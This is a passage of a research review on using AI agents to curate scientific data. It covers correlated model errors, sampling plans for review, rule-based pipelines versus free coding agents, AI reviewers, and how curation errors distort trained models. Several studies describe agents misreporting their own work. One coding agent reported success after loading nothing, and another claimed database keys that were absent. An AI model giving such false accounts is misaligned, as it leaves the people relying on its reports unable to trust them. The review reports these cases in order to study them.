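where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 1%, and disagreement would expose 90% of either model's errors. With a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for written answers from 15 open-weight models, both accept 3.25%. Disagreement then exposes only about two-thirds. The claims were general ones, not scientific records. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated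 errors.

People can also choose which records to check by consequence, without relying on a model's confidence. If a company plans to synthesize the 50 most potent compounds in a dataset, a chemist can check all 50 against their sources. This would catch the error in lab B's compound, whose pIC50 of 10.3 would put it near the top of the list. But if the agent makes the opposite mistake and reads nanomolar as micromolar, a potent compound looks a thousand times weaker and never reaches the list, so the chemist wouldn't check it.

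### How much work ranking saved in FOLIO and MALLS

The clearest measurement of the labour saved comes from logic, not scientific data. FOLIO and MALLS are datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked 275 FOLIO entries and 100 MALLS entries by hand and found wrong formulas in 42.5% and 42% of them, respectively.

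They then tested whether a model could have directed people to these errors. The model read each sentence and formula, answered "yes" (correct), "no" or "?" (uncertain or ambiguous), and proposed a new formula unless it had answered "yes". People would review the entries in this order:

1. malformed answers, which give no usable verdict;
2. "?" answers, where the resulting formulas were least accurate;
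3. "no" answers;
4. "yes" answers, where they were most accurate.

With Google's Gemma 4 31B, the FOLIO dataset reached 90% accuracy after simulated reviewers had checked about 20% of its entries, and the MALLS dataset after about 5%. Correcting the original entries in random order would have required checking 76% of them in either dataset. The simulation assumed that reviewers corrected every error they saw, so real reviewers would need longer.

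Ranking accounts for only part of this saving, because the model's new formulas replaced the old ones even where nobody reviewed them. The number of correct entries in MALLS had to rise from 58 to 90, and people reviewed only about five, so the model must have fixed at least 27 on balance. A laboratory that used the model only to rank records would have to check more of them.

The number of records people must check also depends on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, people had to review about 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS, even with its best-performing prompts.

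The method assumes that the model rarely flags correct entries as wrong. Gemma wrongly flagged about 3% of the correct FOLIO entries, and Brunello and colleagues advise testing this rate on a small sample before using a new model or dataset. The same rate would be a much bigger problem in a dataset with few errors. Among a million records with 1,000 errors, it would produce about 30,000 false alarms, so even if the model caught every error, only about one flag in 31 would be real. Checking flagged records would then still find errors about 30 times as often as checking records at random, but few laboratories could check every flagged record.

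The "yes" answers can also be wrong. Gemma's made up about half of the entries and were more than 97% accurate, which is enough for a 90% accuracy target but not for a 99% one.

### Checking the rules instead of the records

An agent often applies a few rules to many records, so an expert can review the rules directly. Without using an agent, Long, Gravel-Pucillo and colleagues (2026) applied rules this way in *Large-scale manual curation and harmonization of metadata* to harmonize metadata for 212,027 biological samples from 468 studies. For each attribute, they listed the distinct values, mapped each value to a standard term once, and applied the map to all the samples. An agent could draft such a map for an expert to check line by line.

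In ChEMBL, a language-processing model found 44,185 different names for experimental methods in about 663,000 assays. Smit and colleagues estimate that mapping the 2,800 most frequent names by hand would cover about 80% of assays. Each of these mappings would cover about 190 assays on average, compared with about three for each of the remaining 41,000 names. It therefore makes sense to review the mappings for common names one by one and to sample those for rare names. Making fewer decisions may not save a proportional amount of time, because a mapping can take longer to judge than a single record.

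Reviewers can also find errors in the rules that they can't find in the finished records, such as the wrong comparison sign in the eye study. This error is easy to overlook, so a reviewer should run the code on a record whose value is exactly on the boundary.

But a correct rule can still produce a wrong record. For example, a rule that turns "F" into "female" will preserve the error if someone entered the wrong sex. The metadata curators corrected 39 such values only because they could compare several samples from the same patient. The correct rule can also vary between studies, since "stage II" may refer to a disease, a line of treatment or a phase of an experiment. Reviewers need to see some records in context to find these cases.

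People who label text see a similar trade-off. In *DALL*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed five people tools for labelling texts one at a time and tools for writing labelling rules. A professor said that rules save a lot of time but require people to inspect samples repeatedly, and an engineer considered it essential to be able to correct individual labels. The researchers then built a system that combines both approaches and sends people the texts on which the model is least confident and the rules conflict most.

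### Sampling plans in recent projects

Reviewing only flagged records shows how many flags were right, but not how many errors the flags missed. In *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), which covers AI judges in biomedical machine learning, reviewers confirmed 22 of 31 proposed problems and added 79 of their own. The 79 additions still don't show how common problems were, because nobody searched all the material systematically.

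The remedy is to also check a random sample of the records that nobody flagged. This sample can also help correct estimates based on the unchecked data. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) did this for reference data from clinical-trial protocols. People reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and confirmed 35. They also reviewed 24 random items from the rest and confirmed them all. The researchers concluded that their reference data were about as accurate as fully manual work, but finding no errors in 24 items is still consistent with an error rate as high as about 12% in the items they were drawn from.

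Other projects sample by group. *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026) drew up to 100 records from each of 12 assay types and compared the agent's output with expert-curated versions. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) sampled 200 records about research papers, stratified by year, and found that all 200 had the right structure. Two copies of an AI model, not people, checked the content of only 20 of these records.

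The table applies the rule of three to these plans. The last column gives the highest error rate that would still be plausible if checkers found no errors in each sample and missed none.

| Project | Sample | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoAnalysis* | 30 papers at each step | 10% of papers |
| *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction* | 24 random items, plus the 40 least certain | 12% of items outside the 40 |
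| *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata* | Up to 100 records per assay type | 3% within a large type |
| Smit and colleagues | 200 assays, plus 50 from a rare category | 1.5% overall, 6% in the rare category |
| *Deep Academic Survey* | 200 records for structure, 20 for content | 1.5% for structure, 15% for content |

*Deep Academic Survey* also published the random seed, the number that lets others draw the same sample. But its collection keeps growing, and the seed picks different records once the collection changes. A project with a growing dataset should therefore publish the list of records it checked.

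## Which errors can automatic checks and second models catch?

Automatic checks are good at catching errors that break a written rule, such as a repeated identifier or a lost row. They mostly miss values that are wrong but plausible. Second models also miss many of these, but they seem to do better when they can test the data themselves or look up a trusted source. Some of the best results come from tests in which researchers planted the kinds of error they had built their checks to find.

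### Should agents write the code themselves?

Researchers disagree about how much freedom an agent should have. Some let the agent write and run whatever code it thinks the files need. The main argument for this is that the agent can adapt its code to an oddly formatted file. Others only let the agent make choices, such as which column identifies a sample, and use fixed code to test and carry out each one. A reviewer can then inspect every choice, but the agent can't do anything that the fixed code doesn't support.

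*Automated Data Readiness for Scientific AI* (Wilkinson, Anantharaj and colleagues, 2026) argues for fixed code. It warns that agents writing their own code may assume a file format's conventions without checking them, keep no record of what they did, or scale the data using statistics calculated partly from the test set, which gives a model information about the test data that it shouldn't have. The paper doesn't measure how often agents make these mistakes.

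### A pipeline in which agents only propose

In *Schemas That Hold*, Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues (2026) built and tested a pipeline that turns a folder of files from one public study into a database of linked tables. Its agents never write code. Each table needs a key, the column or combination of columns that identifies a row, and links connect each measurement to its sample. A database that enforces keys and links rejects a second row with the same key or a measurement without a sample.

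The pipeline works in eight steps:

1. Code measures the files. It summarizes each column, finds columns that could serve as keys, and works out which tables share identifiers. The agents see these summaries but never the full data.
2. An agent proposes the tables, keys and links by filling in a form with set fields. It has to cite the measurements behind its main decisions, and it may leave a decision open.
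3. Fixed code tests the proposal with 39 types of check. For example, it rejects a key whose values repeat, a link between columns that share too few values, and a proposal that ignores a column without giving a reason.
4. If a check fails, a repair loop starts. Another agent suggests small edits, and the code keeps them only if fewer checks fail than before. If the fault is too big for small edits, or the edits don't help, the first agent redraws the structure once.
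5. Once every check passes, a second loop examines the meaning of the data, such as whether a blank means "missing" or "not applicable". An agent can propose new codes for the values in a column, but the code applies them only if they cover every value found there.
6. A person approves the structure, rejects it, or asks for changes in ordinary language. These changes have to pass the same checks as the agents' proposals.
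7. Code reshapes the data to fit the structure. The person sees how many rows it has set aside so far and decides whether to approve the load.
8. Code loads the data and quarantines any row it can't place, which means setting the row aside with a stated reason. After each batch, the loaded and quarantined rows must add up to the rows that went in. If they don't, the code undoes the batch.

Rankothge and colleagues ran this pipeline five times on each of five public biomedical datasets. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to propose the structure and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for the other agents. Ten of the 25 first proposals failed at least one check. In one of them, the agent used the subject number alone as a key, although each of seven patient groups had its own numbering. That database would have loaded without an error and mixed up different people who had the same number.

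The loops repaired nine of the ten proposals. A reviewer fixed the last with a one-line comment that "platform only matters for the metabolite". In every run, the pipeline either loaded or quarantined each of the 45.4 million values.

The checks caught all ten faulty proposals, but Rankothge and colleagues counted a proposal as faulty only if it failed a check, so a fault that no check covers wouldn't appear in the count. It is somewhat reassuring that all five runs on each dataset ended with the same keys. However, the checks don't test which table a descriptive column belongs in, and this varied between runs.

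The checks also passed a structure that the reviewers wanted to change. In a dataset on human bacteria, 162 samples came from 54 people, and in all five runs the reviewers had to ask for a separate table of people. The reviewers were the researchers themselves, so the test doesn't show how well an outside scientist would do.

Quarantining rows had an unplanned benefit for an earlier version of a Covid-19 dataset. This version lacked two identifier columns, so different protein measurements appeared under the same gene symbol. The pipeline quarantined 32,453 rows as duplicates instead of merging them. The researchers saw that these rows had different values and realized that an identifier was missing.

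### The same files with a free coding agent

Rankothge and colleagues also gave the folders to Gemini CLI, a general-purpose coding agent, running on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It preserved every value in 24 of 25 runs. In the other run, it loaded nothing and still reported success.

The agent's databases were less consistent. Only 17 of the 25 runs produced a database that enforced a key on every measurement table and all the required links. In one run, the agent reported keys on every table, though four of the seven tables had none. In another, it stored every measurement as text. On two of the datasets, the agent produced five different layouts in five runs.

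This evidence against free coding has limits. The agent changed no values in the runs that loaded data, and every key it declared was right. It also avoided the key errors in the pipeline's first proposals. A missing key doesn't itself make a value wrong, though it leaves the database open to duplicates later. Rankothge and colleagues tested only one agent with one prompt, and they acknowledge that a prompt asking for enforced keys might have narrowed the gap. Neither approach was much cheaper, with a median cost per run of $0.24 to $0.44 for the pipeline and $0.26 to $0.65 for the agent, depending on the dataset.

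The agent did worse when the data contained a contradiction. The researchers listed one breast cancer sample twice with different subtypes, and in all three runs the agent designed the table so that both labels counted as valid. One of its three reports didn't mention the conflict. The pipeline kept the first label and quarantined the second. The quarantine flags the conflict but doesn't resolve it, because the first label may be the wrong one.

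### Nine planted errors, and the kind nobody planted

The conflicting label was one of nine errors that Rankothge and colleagues planted, each in its own copy of the data. None passed silently.

| Planted error | What the pipeline did |
|---|---|
| Row one cell short | Quarantined the row |
| The word "high" among numbers | Quarantined the value |
| Duplicated row | Kept one copy and quarantined the other |
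| Sample with two different labels | Kept the first label and quarantined the second |
| Blank sample identifier | Quarantined the row's 184 values |
| Three cells with no value | Loaded them as missing |
| "about 12" in a column of numbers | Left the cell blank and logged the change |
| Sample absent from the label file | Created a placeholder and logged it |
| Sample identifier in lower case | Flagged a possible typing error and logged it |

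All nine are faults of structure or format, and none is a plausible wrong value. If someone swapped the subtype labels of two tumours, each sample would still appear once, both labels would be valid, and the row counts would match, so none of the checks that Rankothge and colleagues describe would catch the swap. The pipeline would also load lab B's 0.05 unchanged. A wrong recoding could pass too. Software in the Harmonia demonstration mapped all three tumour grades to "Low Grade", and this mapping would meet the pipeline's condition because it covers every value. The person approving the structure would have to notice the error.

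A fixed check can catch some swapped labels if it uses scientific knowledge. For instance, a sample labelled female normally shouldn't show activity in genes found only on the Y chromosome. But someone has to write a rule like this for each field, and many labels can't be checked against the data in this way.

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how testing a check on planted errors can make it look more reliable than it is. The study used rules to check agents that extract values from technical datasheets. The rules caught all 50 planted faults and raised no false alarms in 207 other runs that had extracted the right value. But the researchers had created the faults by removing the same tools whose use the rules check, and they say the result holds only for such faults.

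Errors that agents make on their own are harder to catch. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents built computer models of factories, and 30 of their 243 attempts ended in silent errors. Testing whether a model could be built and run caught none of these. Eight further checks on the model's behaviour caught 16, but not the errors that came from misreading the task. In nine attempts, for example, the agents were told that demand had doubled. The starting model already included this increase, but the agents doubled demand again, so the finished model ran with four times the original demand.

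### Checks that run while the agent works

Yan and colleagues chose a middle way with RADAR, the system they built to reduce silent errors like those they had found in DS-STAR. The agent can still write database queries and Python code, but it has to submit each operation in a standard form that names its inputs. The software then compares the operation with what it has recorded about the data. Its checks include the following:

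- **Values that don't exist:** if a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and shows the agent the real values. It does this only when it has a complete list, because a value missing from a preview may appear further down the file.
- **Merges without a pairing rule:** RADAR asks the agent to say how the rows correspond, or to confirm that it wants every combination. This stops the error that turned two top-five rankings into a table of 25 rows.
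- **Unknown columns:** RADAR rejects a column name that appears in none of the inputs.
- **Empty results:** RADAR delivers the result along with the values that failed to match. The agent decides what to do, since an empty result can be correct.

In the main test, published in September 2026, DS-STAR and RADAR both ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Across 1,054 data-analysis tasks, DS-STAR made 405 silent errors and RADAR made 289. RADAR also left fewer tasks without a result (24, compared with 84), so it didn't reduce silent errors simply by refusing to answer. However, 28.1% of the results RADAR delivered were still silently wrong.

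Most of the improvement came from fewer wrong transformations, which fell from 12.4% of delivered results (about 120 tasks) to 3.7% (about 38). Errors of scope or selection fell only slightly, from 17.6% (about 171 tasks) to 15.6% (about 161), probably because a rule can check whether "USA" appears in a column but not whether the scientist wanted data from the USA.

The checks account for only part of RADAR's reduction in silent errors. RADAR also profiles the source files before the analysis and records which parts it has inspected. When Yan and colleagues switched off the checks and repairs, the number of silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they limited the initial exploration to basic information about the files, it rose to 409, about the same as with DS-STAR. Giving an agent more information about its files may therefore help as much as checking its operations.

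### Pre-built transformations

REDI, the system that Wilkinson and colleagues released in July 2026, restricts an agent more tightly. It offers more than 25 functions for preparing scientific data, which a coding agent such as Claude Code can call instead of writing its own. The functions contain knowledge that an agent might lack. For example, one encoding of protein sequences represents a gap as 21, and using 20 instead silently corrupts a model's training.

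Wilkinson and colleagues compared REDI's output with reference data from climate science, protein research, materials science and nuclear fusion. The protein, materials and fusion data matched to within rounding. Temperatures in the climate data differed by about 0.01 degrees on average.

The drawback is less flexibility. For a type of data it doesn't support, REDI only suggests a plan, which the scientist has to check and carry out. This feature is at an early stage, and its suggestions follow general rules that may not suit the project. For instance, it recommended moving climate data to a different grid, which the researchers say may be unnecessary or unwanted for high-resolution models. Someone also has to write and maintain a module for each new field. An error in a shared function would affect everyone who uses it, although a single correction would fix it for all of them.

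Wilkinson and colleagues tested REDI on datasets that already had established preparation scripts, so the test shows that REDI can reproduce known pipelines. They didn't run an agent that writes its own code, so the comparison can't settle which design handles unfamiliar data better. A laboratory with standard formats probably loses little by using fixed functions. For files in unusual formats, it could let an agent write the code that reads them and then apply fixed checks to the keys, units and row counts of the result.

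### Right answers from wrong computations

Another way to check an agent's code is to run it on a case with a known answer. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, show why a matching answer isn't enough. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write database queries for 100 questions, using three prompts, and compared the answers and the steps with reference queries. Between 20 and 24 answers per prompt were right, but the steps behind 11 to 13 of these failed the comparison, for instance because of a missing filter or a wrong join.

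A query with a missing filter can give the right answer if the current data happen to contain nothing that the filter would remove. It may then give wrong answers once new records arrive, a particular risk for a pipeline that a laboratory wants to reuse. The true share of lucky answers is probably lower than these figures, because the checker also flags some valid queries that differ in form from the reference. The model was small, the questions came from general databases, and the samples of right answers were tiny.

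A record of an agent's steps can show an action that had no effect. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) planted failures in which an agent attempted a change that never took place. A reviewing system that compared the record with the final state caught them, but two other AI reviewers with access to the same record missed them. In data integration, the equivalent check is to confirm in the finished table that lab B's values changed from 0.05 to 50, even if the log contains the conversion.

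### Second models as reviewers

Unlike fixed checks, a second model can in principle judge whether a value makes sense, but one did poorly in the clearest test on extracted data. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) planted 39 errors in a table of data that a person had extracted from ten documents on health and urban planning. When asked to compare the table carefully with the documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 2 of the errors.

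The model confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates as correct. It also missed the entries that the researchers had swapped between columns or rows, and cited page numbers in support of the misplaced entries. Fixed checks are also likely to miss such swaps, so adding this model as a reviewer to the pipeline of Rankothge and colleagues wouldn't have enabled the pipeline to catch them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models would very probably do better. The researchers also made the task difficult by giving the model five documents at a time and a single general instruction, because they wanted to test a quick method rather than the best possible one. A laboratory in a hurry might well use the same method.

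Newer AI reviewers have also missed most planted errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 scientific papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system, built on a small model, mentioned 27% of the errors, and the best system using a much larger model mentioned 21%. Reviewers often missed numbers that didn't agree with each other. In some cases, the error was identified in the system's working notes but left out of its final review.

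Models find errors that people have missed. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) had experts label research papers by how their datasets were created and annotated, and a second expert checked the labels. When the researchers re-examined 100 of the labels with the help of GPT-4.1 mini, they found that 26% were still wrong. People had often overlooked small details, and many errors came from mistaking human annotations for a model's. The automatic labels contained similar mistakes, so the model was useful for finding possible errors but could not reliably decide which labels were correct.

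In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), an expert identified four errors in how papers on microbes and cancer presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of these, but it also found three that the expert had missed. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds more widely, a model works better as an addition to an expert than as a replacement.

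Using a model as a second reader can also create a lot of work. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, compared people's and models' decisions about which of roughly 1,000 papers belonged in six literature reviews. They sorted 108 disagreements by cause and attributed only five to human error. Most of the others arose because the models misjudged a paper's topic or interpreted a term too broadly or too narrowly. In one review, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated almost any claim of relevance to industry as evidence that the study was carried out in industry. If the researchers had accepted every paper that either it or GPT-4.1 mini chose, they would have had 228 papers instead of the 33 a person selected.

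### Reviewers that can test the data

These weak results may be partly because many AI reviewers read only what the agent wrote. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied models that score each step of a data analysis. General-purpose scoring models tended to accept a step if its code had run. In one case, an agent said it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre zone on a map of deforestation, and the program reported that it had saved the image. The scoring model marked the step as correct even though the zone was missing from the map. General-purpose models also penalized harmless mistakes, such as guessing a column name and then correcting it after an error message.

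Qiu and colleagues trained a small reviewer model, DataPRM, that can run its own code to inspect the data between steps. Using DataPRM to choose among an agent's several attempts improved results on a scientific and a financial benchmark, and worked better than having a model 58 times the size judge its own work. DataPRM was also trained on more than 7,000 examples of good and bad steps, so access to the data explains only part of its success.

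AI systems can also check their claims against databases that experts have curated. GeneAgent, from the US National Institutes of Health, does this when it describes the function of a group of genes. NIH (2025) reports that two experts reviewed GeneAgent's verdicts on 132 claims and judged 92% of the verdicts correct. This is one of the few encouraging results on scientific material, though the claims came from only ten groups of genes. The method also needs a database that already contains the answer, and there usually isn't one for a laboratory's new measurements.

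Finding an error doesn't guarantee that the agent will fix it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents on general computing tasks. The agents checked their own work more than 99% of the time, but many wrong solutions passed these checks. When a check did expose an error, the agents repaired it in only 49% of cases.

### Why two models make the same mistake

The formula from Gorbett and colleagues shows that a second model adds little if its errors overlap with those of the first. The models' accuracy figures don't show how much their errors overlap. If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another 5%, they both accept 0.5% of false claims when their errors are independent, but 5% when the first model accepts every false claim that the second does.

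*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that models agree more often on wrong answers if they come from the same company or share a basic design. On one set of questions, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. One was probably an extension of the other.

Models that have little in common can also choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often didn't select it.

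Using models from different families may only slightly reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues tested this using signals from inside the models instead of their written answers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%), and with another way of reading the signals it was slightly higher (8.9% across, 8.4% within). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A laboratory would therefore do better to test a particular pair on its own data than to assume that models from different developers make different errors.

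Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that works without knowing the correct answers. They ask both models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that compound A is more potent than compound B, and that it is less potent. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It can't expose the rest because a model that has the two compounds the wrong way round will accept the false claim and reject the true one, so its answers will be consistent.

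Models can also make the same error because they are given the same incomplete evidence. A second model, like a human reviewer, needs the note under lab B's table to catch the unit error, so giving it the original file is likely to help more than choosing a different model.

### Which check suits which error

The table compares the three kinds of review. The figures come from different tasks, so they aren't comparable across a row. Several of the human results come from programmers or crowdworkers, not scientists.

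| Kind of error | Fixed checks | Second models | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken structure or format | Recorded all nine planted errors (Rankothge and colleagues) | Rarely needed | Needed mainly to settle conflicts |
| Wrong transformation | Fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of results with RADAR (Yan and colleagues) | May accept a step because its code ran (Qiu and colleagues) | Between 1 and 9 of 12 people fixed the defect, depending on the task |
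| Missing records | Row counts catch losses during loading, but not files the agent never opened | A few useful additions among many duplicates (Stewart-Evans and colleagues) | 3 of 12 people fixed the attendance task |
| Wrong scope or selection | Barely changed with RADAR, from 17.6% to 15.6% of results | No detection rate in these tests | Seto noticed that his results covered only four states |
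| Plausible wrong value, such as a swapped label | Missed unless a rule connects the value to other data | Missed all the swaps (Stewart-Evans and colleagues) | About 77%, with the source on the same screen |
| Wrong definition | Missed unless someone has turned the definition into a rule | May misread the definition themselves (Mäntylä and colleagues) | 31% of crowdworkers' checks caught it |

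## How do curation errors change a model trained on the data?

Some errors get past every check and end up in a machine-learning model's training data. Random errors usually make the model less accurate, but more data can often compensate for them. Systematic errors do more harm because the model learns to reproduce them, and more data from the same pipeline reinforces them. If the test data also come from that pipeline, the model can score well and still be badly wrong. The mathematics behind these effects is well established, but measurements on scientific data are scarcer, and the most detailed ones use an invented set of materials.

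A model learns to predict a label, such as a compound's pIC50, from inputs, such as its structure. Researchers train it on most of the data and hold back the rest as a test set. Curation errors can affect the result in four ways:

- Wrong labels give the model wrong answers to learn from, such as a pIC50 that is three units too high.
- Wrong input values distort the relationship between inputs and labels.
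- Missing or duplicated records change how often the model sees each kind of case.
- Leakage gives the model information that it wouldn't have in real use, which inflates its test score.

### Random errors in the labels

A classifier is a model that sorts records into classes, such as active and inactive compounds. Suppose there are K classes and each training label has a chance e of being wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. Each wrong class then gets a share e/(K − 1) of the labels, and the right class keeps 1 − e. The right class is still the most common one if

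1 − e > e/(K − 1), which is the same as e < (K − 1)/K

With two classes the limit is 50%, and with ten it is 90%. Below the limit, a classifier that has seen enough similar records can be right by predicting their most common label, even if many of the labels were wrong. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) gives the same limit and a stricter one of 50% for errors that aren't spread evenly, such as when mislabeled records from one class always get the same wrong label.

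More training data can keep a classifier from copying label errors. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) show this in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* with a toy problem that has eight points and a 25% label error rate. With eight training examples, one per point, a classifier that fits every label also copies the errors, so it predicts the true label for 75% of the points. With 32 examples, each point appears about four times and the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, so the classifier gets every point right.

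Random errors in the test set make a model look worse than it is. Let a be the model's true accuracy. A prediction counts as correct if the model and the label are both right, or if both are wrong in the same way. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(K − 1)

With two classes and a label error rate of 0.10, a model with a true accuracy of 0.95 would score 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86, and even a perfect model would score only 0.90. The ranking of models stays the same, though. A model with a true accuracy of 0.90 would score 0.82, so a gap of five points shrinks to four. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers can safely use such data to choose between models.

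One would also expect a true accuracy of 0.90 from a model that has memorized training labels of which 10% are wrong. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) uses this relationship in reverse to estimate a dataset's error rate from a model's test score.

These results assume that errors occur at random within each class, but an agent's errors often don't. In the earlier cell line example, an agent mislabelled 60 of 100 samples from rare lines. If it gave all 60 the same wrong term, that term would outnumber the right one. Training a model on ten times as many such samples would make it more confident in the wrong term.

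Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared evenly spread errors with concentrated ones. They trained a small text classifier on 2,818 short business messages that a language model had written and labelled, and it answered 86.9% of test questions correctly. Changing 10% of the training labels at random made no detectable difference, but changing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, and changing 40% lowered it by 8.7. Changing 20% of the labels to the option most easily confused with the right one lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice the loss from the same rate of random errors.

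Each of these losses comes from a single run on business text. The researchers also used the test data to work out which options were easily confused, and this may exaggerate the difference. Still, the concentrated errors are probably more like an agent's mistakes than random errors are. For example, GPT-4o labelled "BJ cells" as "BJ-derived cell line", a term close to the right one.

### Random errors in the inputs

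Errors in the inputs have a less familiar effect. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line that predicts a compound's effect in cells from its pIC50 against an enzyme. Random errors in the pIC50 values spread the points out sideways, which flattens the line. With enough data, the slope shrinks by the factor

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

The 2013 analysis *Comparability of Mixed IC50 Data* put the standard deviation of pIC50 measurements pooled from different sources at 0.68. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1.2, the ratio of the fitted slope to the true slope is 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.46) = 0.76, so the fitted slope is about a quarter too small. If a tenth of the values, chosen at random, also had a thousandfold unit error, the ratio would fall to 0.53.

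The number of records doesn't appear in this formula, so more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong slope. By contrast, random errors in the label scatter the points up and down but leave the slope right on average.

Whether the flattening matters depends on what the model is for. The flattened line still gives the best straight-line predictions for new compounds whose pIC50 values contain errors of the same size. But it understates how strongly potency affects cells, and it predicts poorly for compounds measured more carefully.

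### How a model learns a laboratory's mistake

Suppose half of a model's training records come from lab A and half from lab B, and the unit error has made all of lab B's pIC50 labels three units too high. If the model can't distinguish the two labs' compounds, its predictions will be about 1.5 units too high for all of them. If it can, its predictions will be correct for lab A's compounds and three units too high for any compound that resembles lab B's, including new ones.

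Deleting the column that names the laboratory may not prevent this, because a compound's structure can reveal where it came from. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) trained a model to predict, from a molecule's structure alone, which of 1,815 prolific authors had published it. The model ranked the right author first 27% of the time and in the top five 60% of the time. Guessing from how often each author appeared would have put the right one in the top five about 0.15% of the time.

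A second model then predicted whether a molecule was active against a given protein. Its inputs were the protein's name and the first model's predictions of who made the molecule, but not the molecule's structure. Its AUC, here the chance that it ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, was 0.652. A model that was given the structure reached 0.656, so the predicted author was nearly as useful as the structure.

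This result is less damning than it sounds because the second model indirectly received some chemical information. The guesses about the author came from the structure, and Blevins and Quigley could recover many structural details from them. Both models were also fairly weak, given that random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the experiment didn't involve unit errors. But it does show that a model could get the information needed to apply one laboratory's error to the kind of compound that laboratory works on.

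Systematic errors of this type have reached real training data. In *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced a hundredfold unit error from a battery-materials paper into a database used in a machine-learning study. They didn't compare models trained with and without the error, so its effect on predictions is unknown.

### Test sets that reward the mistake

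A test set from the same pipeline would hide lab B's error. Suppose a good model is typically off by 0.5 pIC50 units, and half of the test records come from each laboratory. One model has learned to add three units to lab B's compounds, and another somehow predicts the true values for both laboratories. Their average errors would be roughly as follows:

| Model | Error measured on the pipeline's test set | Error measured against the true values |
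|---|---|---|
| Copies lab B's unit error | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Predicts the true values | 1.75 | 0.5 |

Random errors in a test set make every model look worse, but errors that training and test data share can make a bad model look good. A researcher who chooses the model with the better test score may therefore choose the wrong one. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) warns that models trained on wrong labels can appear much more accurate than they are when the test labels are also wrong.

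Testing the model on laboratories whose data it hasn't seen would expose this mistake. A model trained without lab B's data would be about three units too low on nearly all of lab B's compounds, and an error that consistent should prompt someone to check the units. Blevins and Quigley recommend splitting data by author or laboratory for a related reason, to find out how much a model relies on knowing the source. But if the pipeline makes the same unit error for every laboratory, no split will reveal it, and the researcher would need some correct values from outside the pipeline.

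### Missing records and duplicated ones

Losing records at random leaves the model with a smaller but still representative sample, but pipelines often lose records systematically. For example, laboratories commonly report weak compounds as ">10 µM", which means the true value was above the highest concentration tested. A script that replaces non-numeric entries with blanks would remove these compounds and keep the potent ones. The model would then tend to overestimate the potency of new compounds. The test set wouldn't show this, because the weak compounds would be missing from it too.

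Duplicated records get extra weight in training. Many records can be duplicated when several repositories or studies contain the same data. Before training *GeneMamba* (2025), a model of gene activity in single cells, its developers removed about 41% of the 50.7 million cells in their source collection as duplicates.

Duplicates do more damage when one copy is in the training data and another is in the test set. Failed entity matching can create these duplicates. For example, a pipeline that doesn't recognize STI-571 as imatinib keeps two records for one drug. If the researcher then puts a random 80% of records in the training set, a test record with one unrecognized duplicate has an 80% chance that its copy is in the training data. With two duplicates, the chance that at least one is there rises to 96%.

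The model can answer such test questions from memory. If its real accuracy is 70% and it has memorized the answers for 30% of the test records, it will score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%. That score is a poor estimate of how it would do on a new drug.

Removing exact copies doesn't fully solve the problem, because different samples from one patient can also be very similar. *A vision foundation model for single-cell biology via spatial gene cartography* (2026) counts each cell once, reserves about 25 entire studies for testing, and splits the remaining studies so that no donor has cells in both the training and the validation data.

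### Leakage in 2,047 datasets

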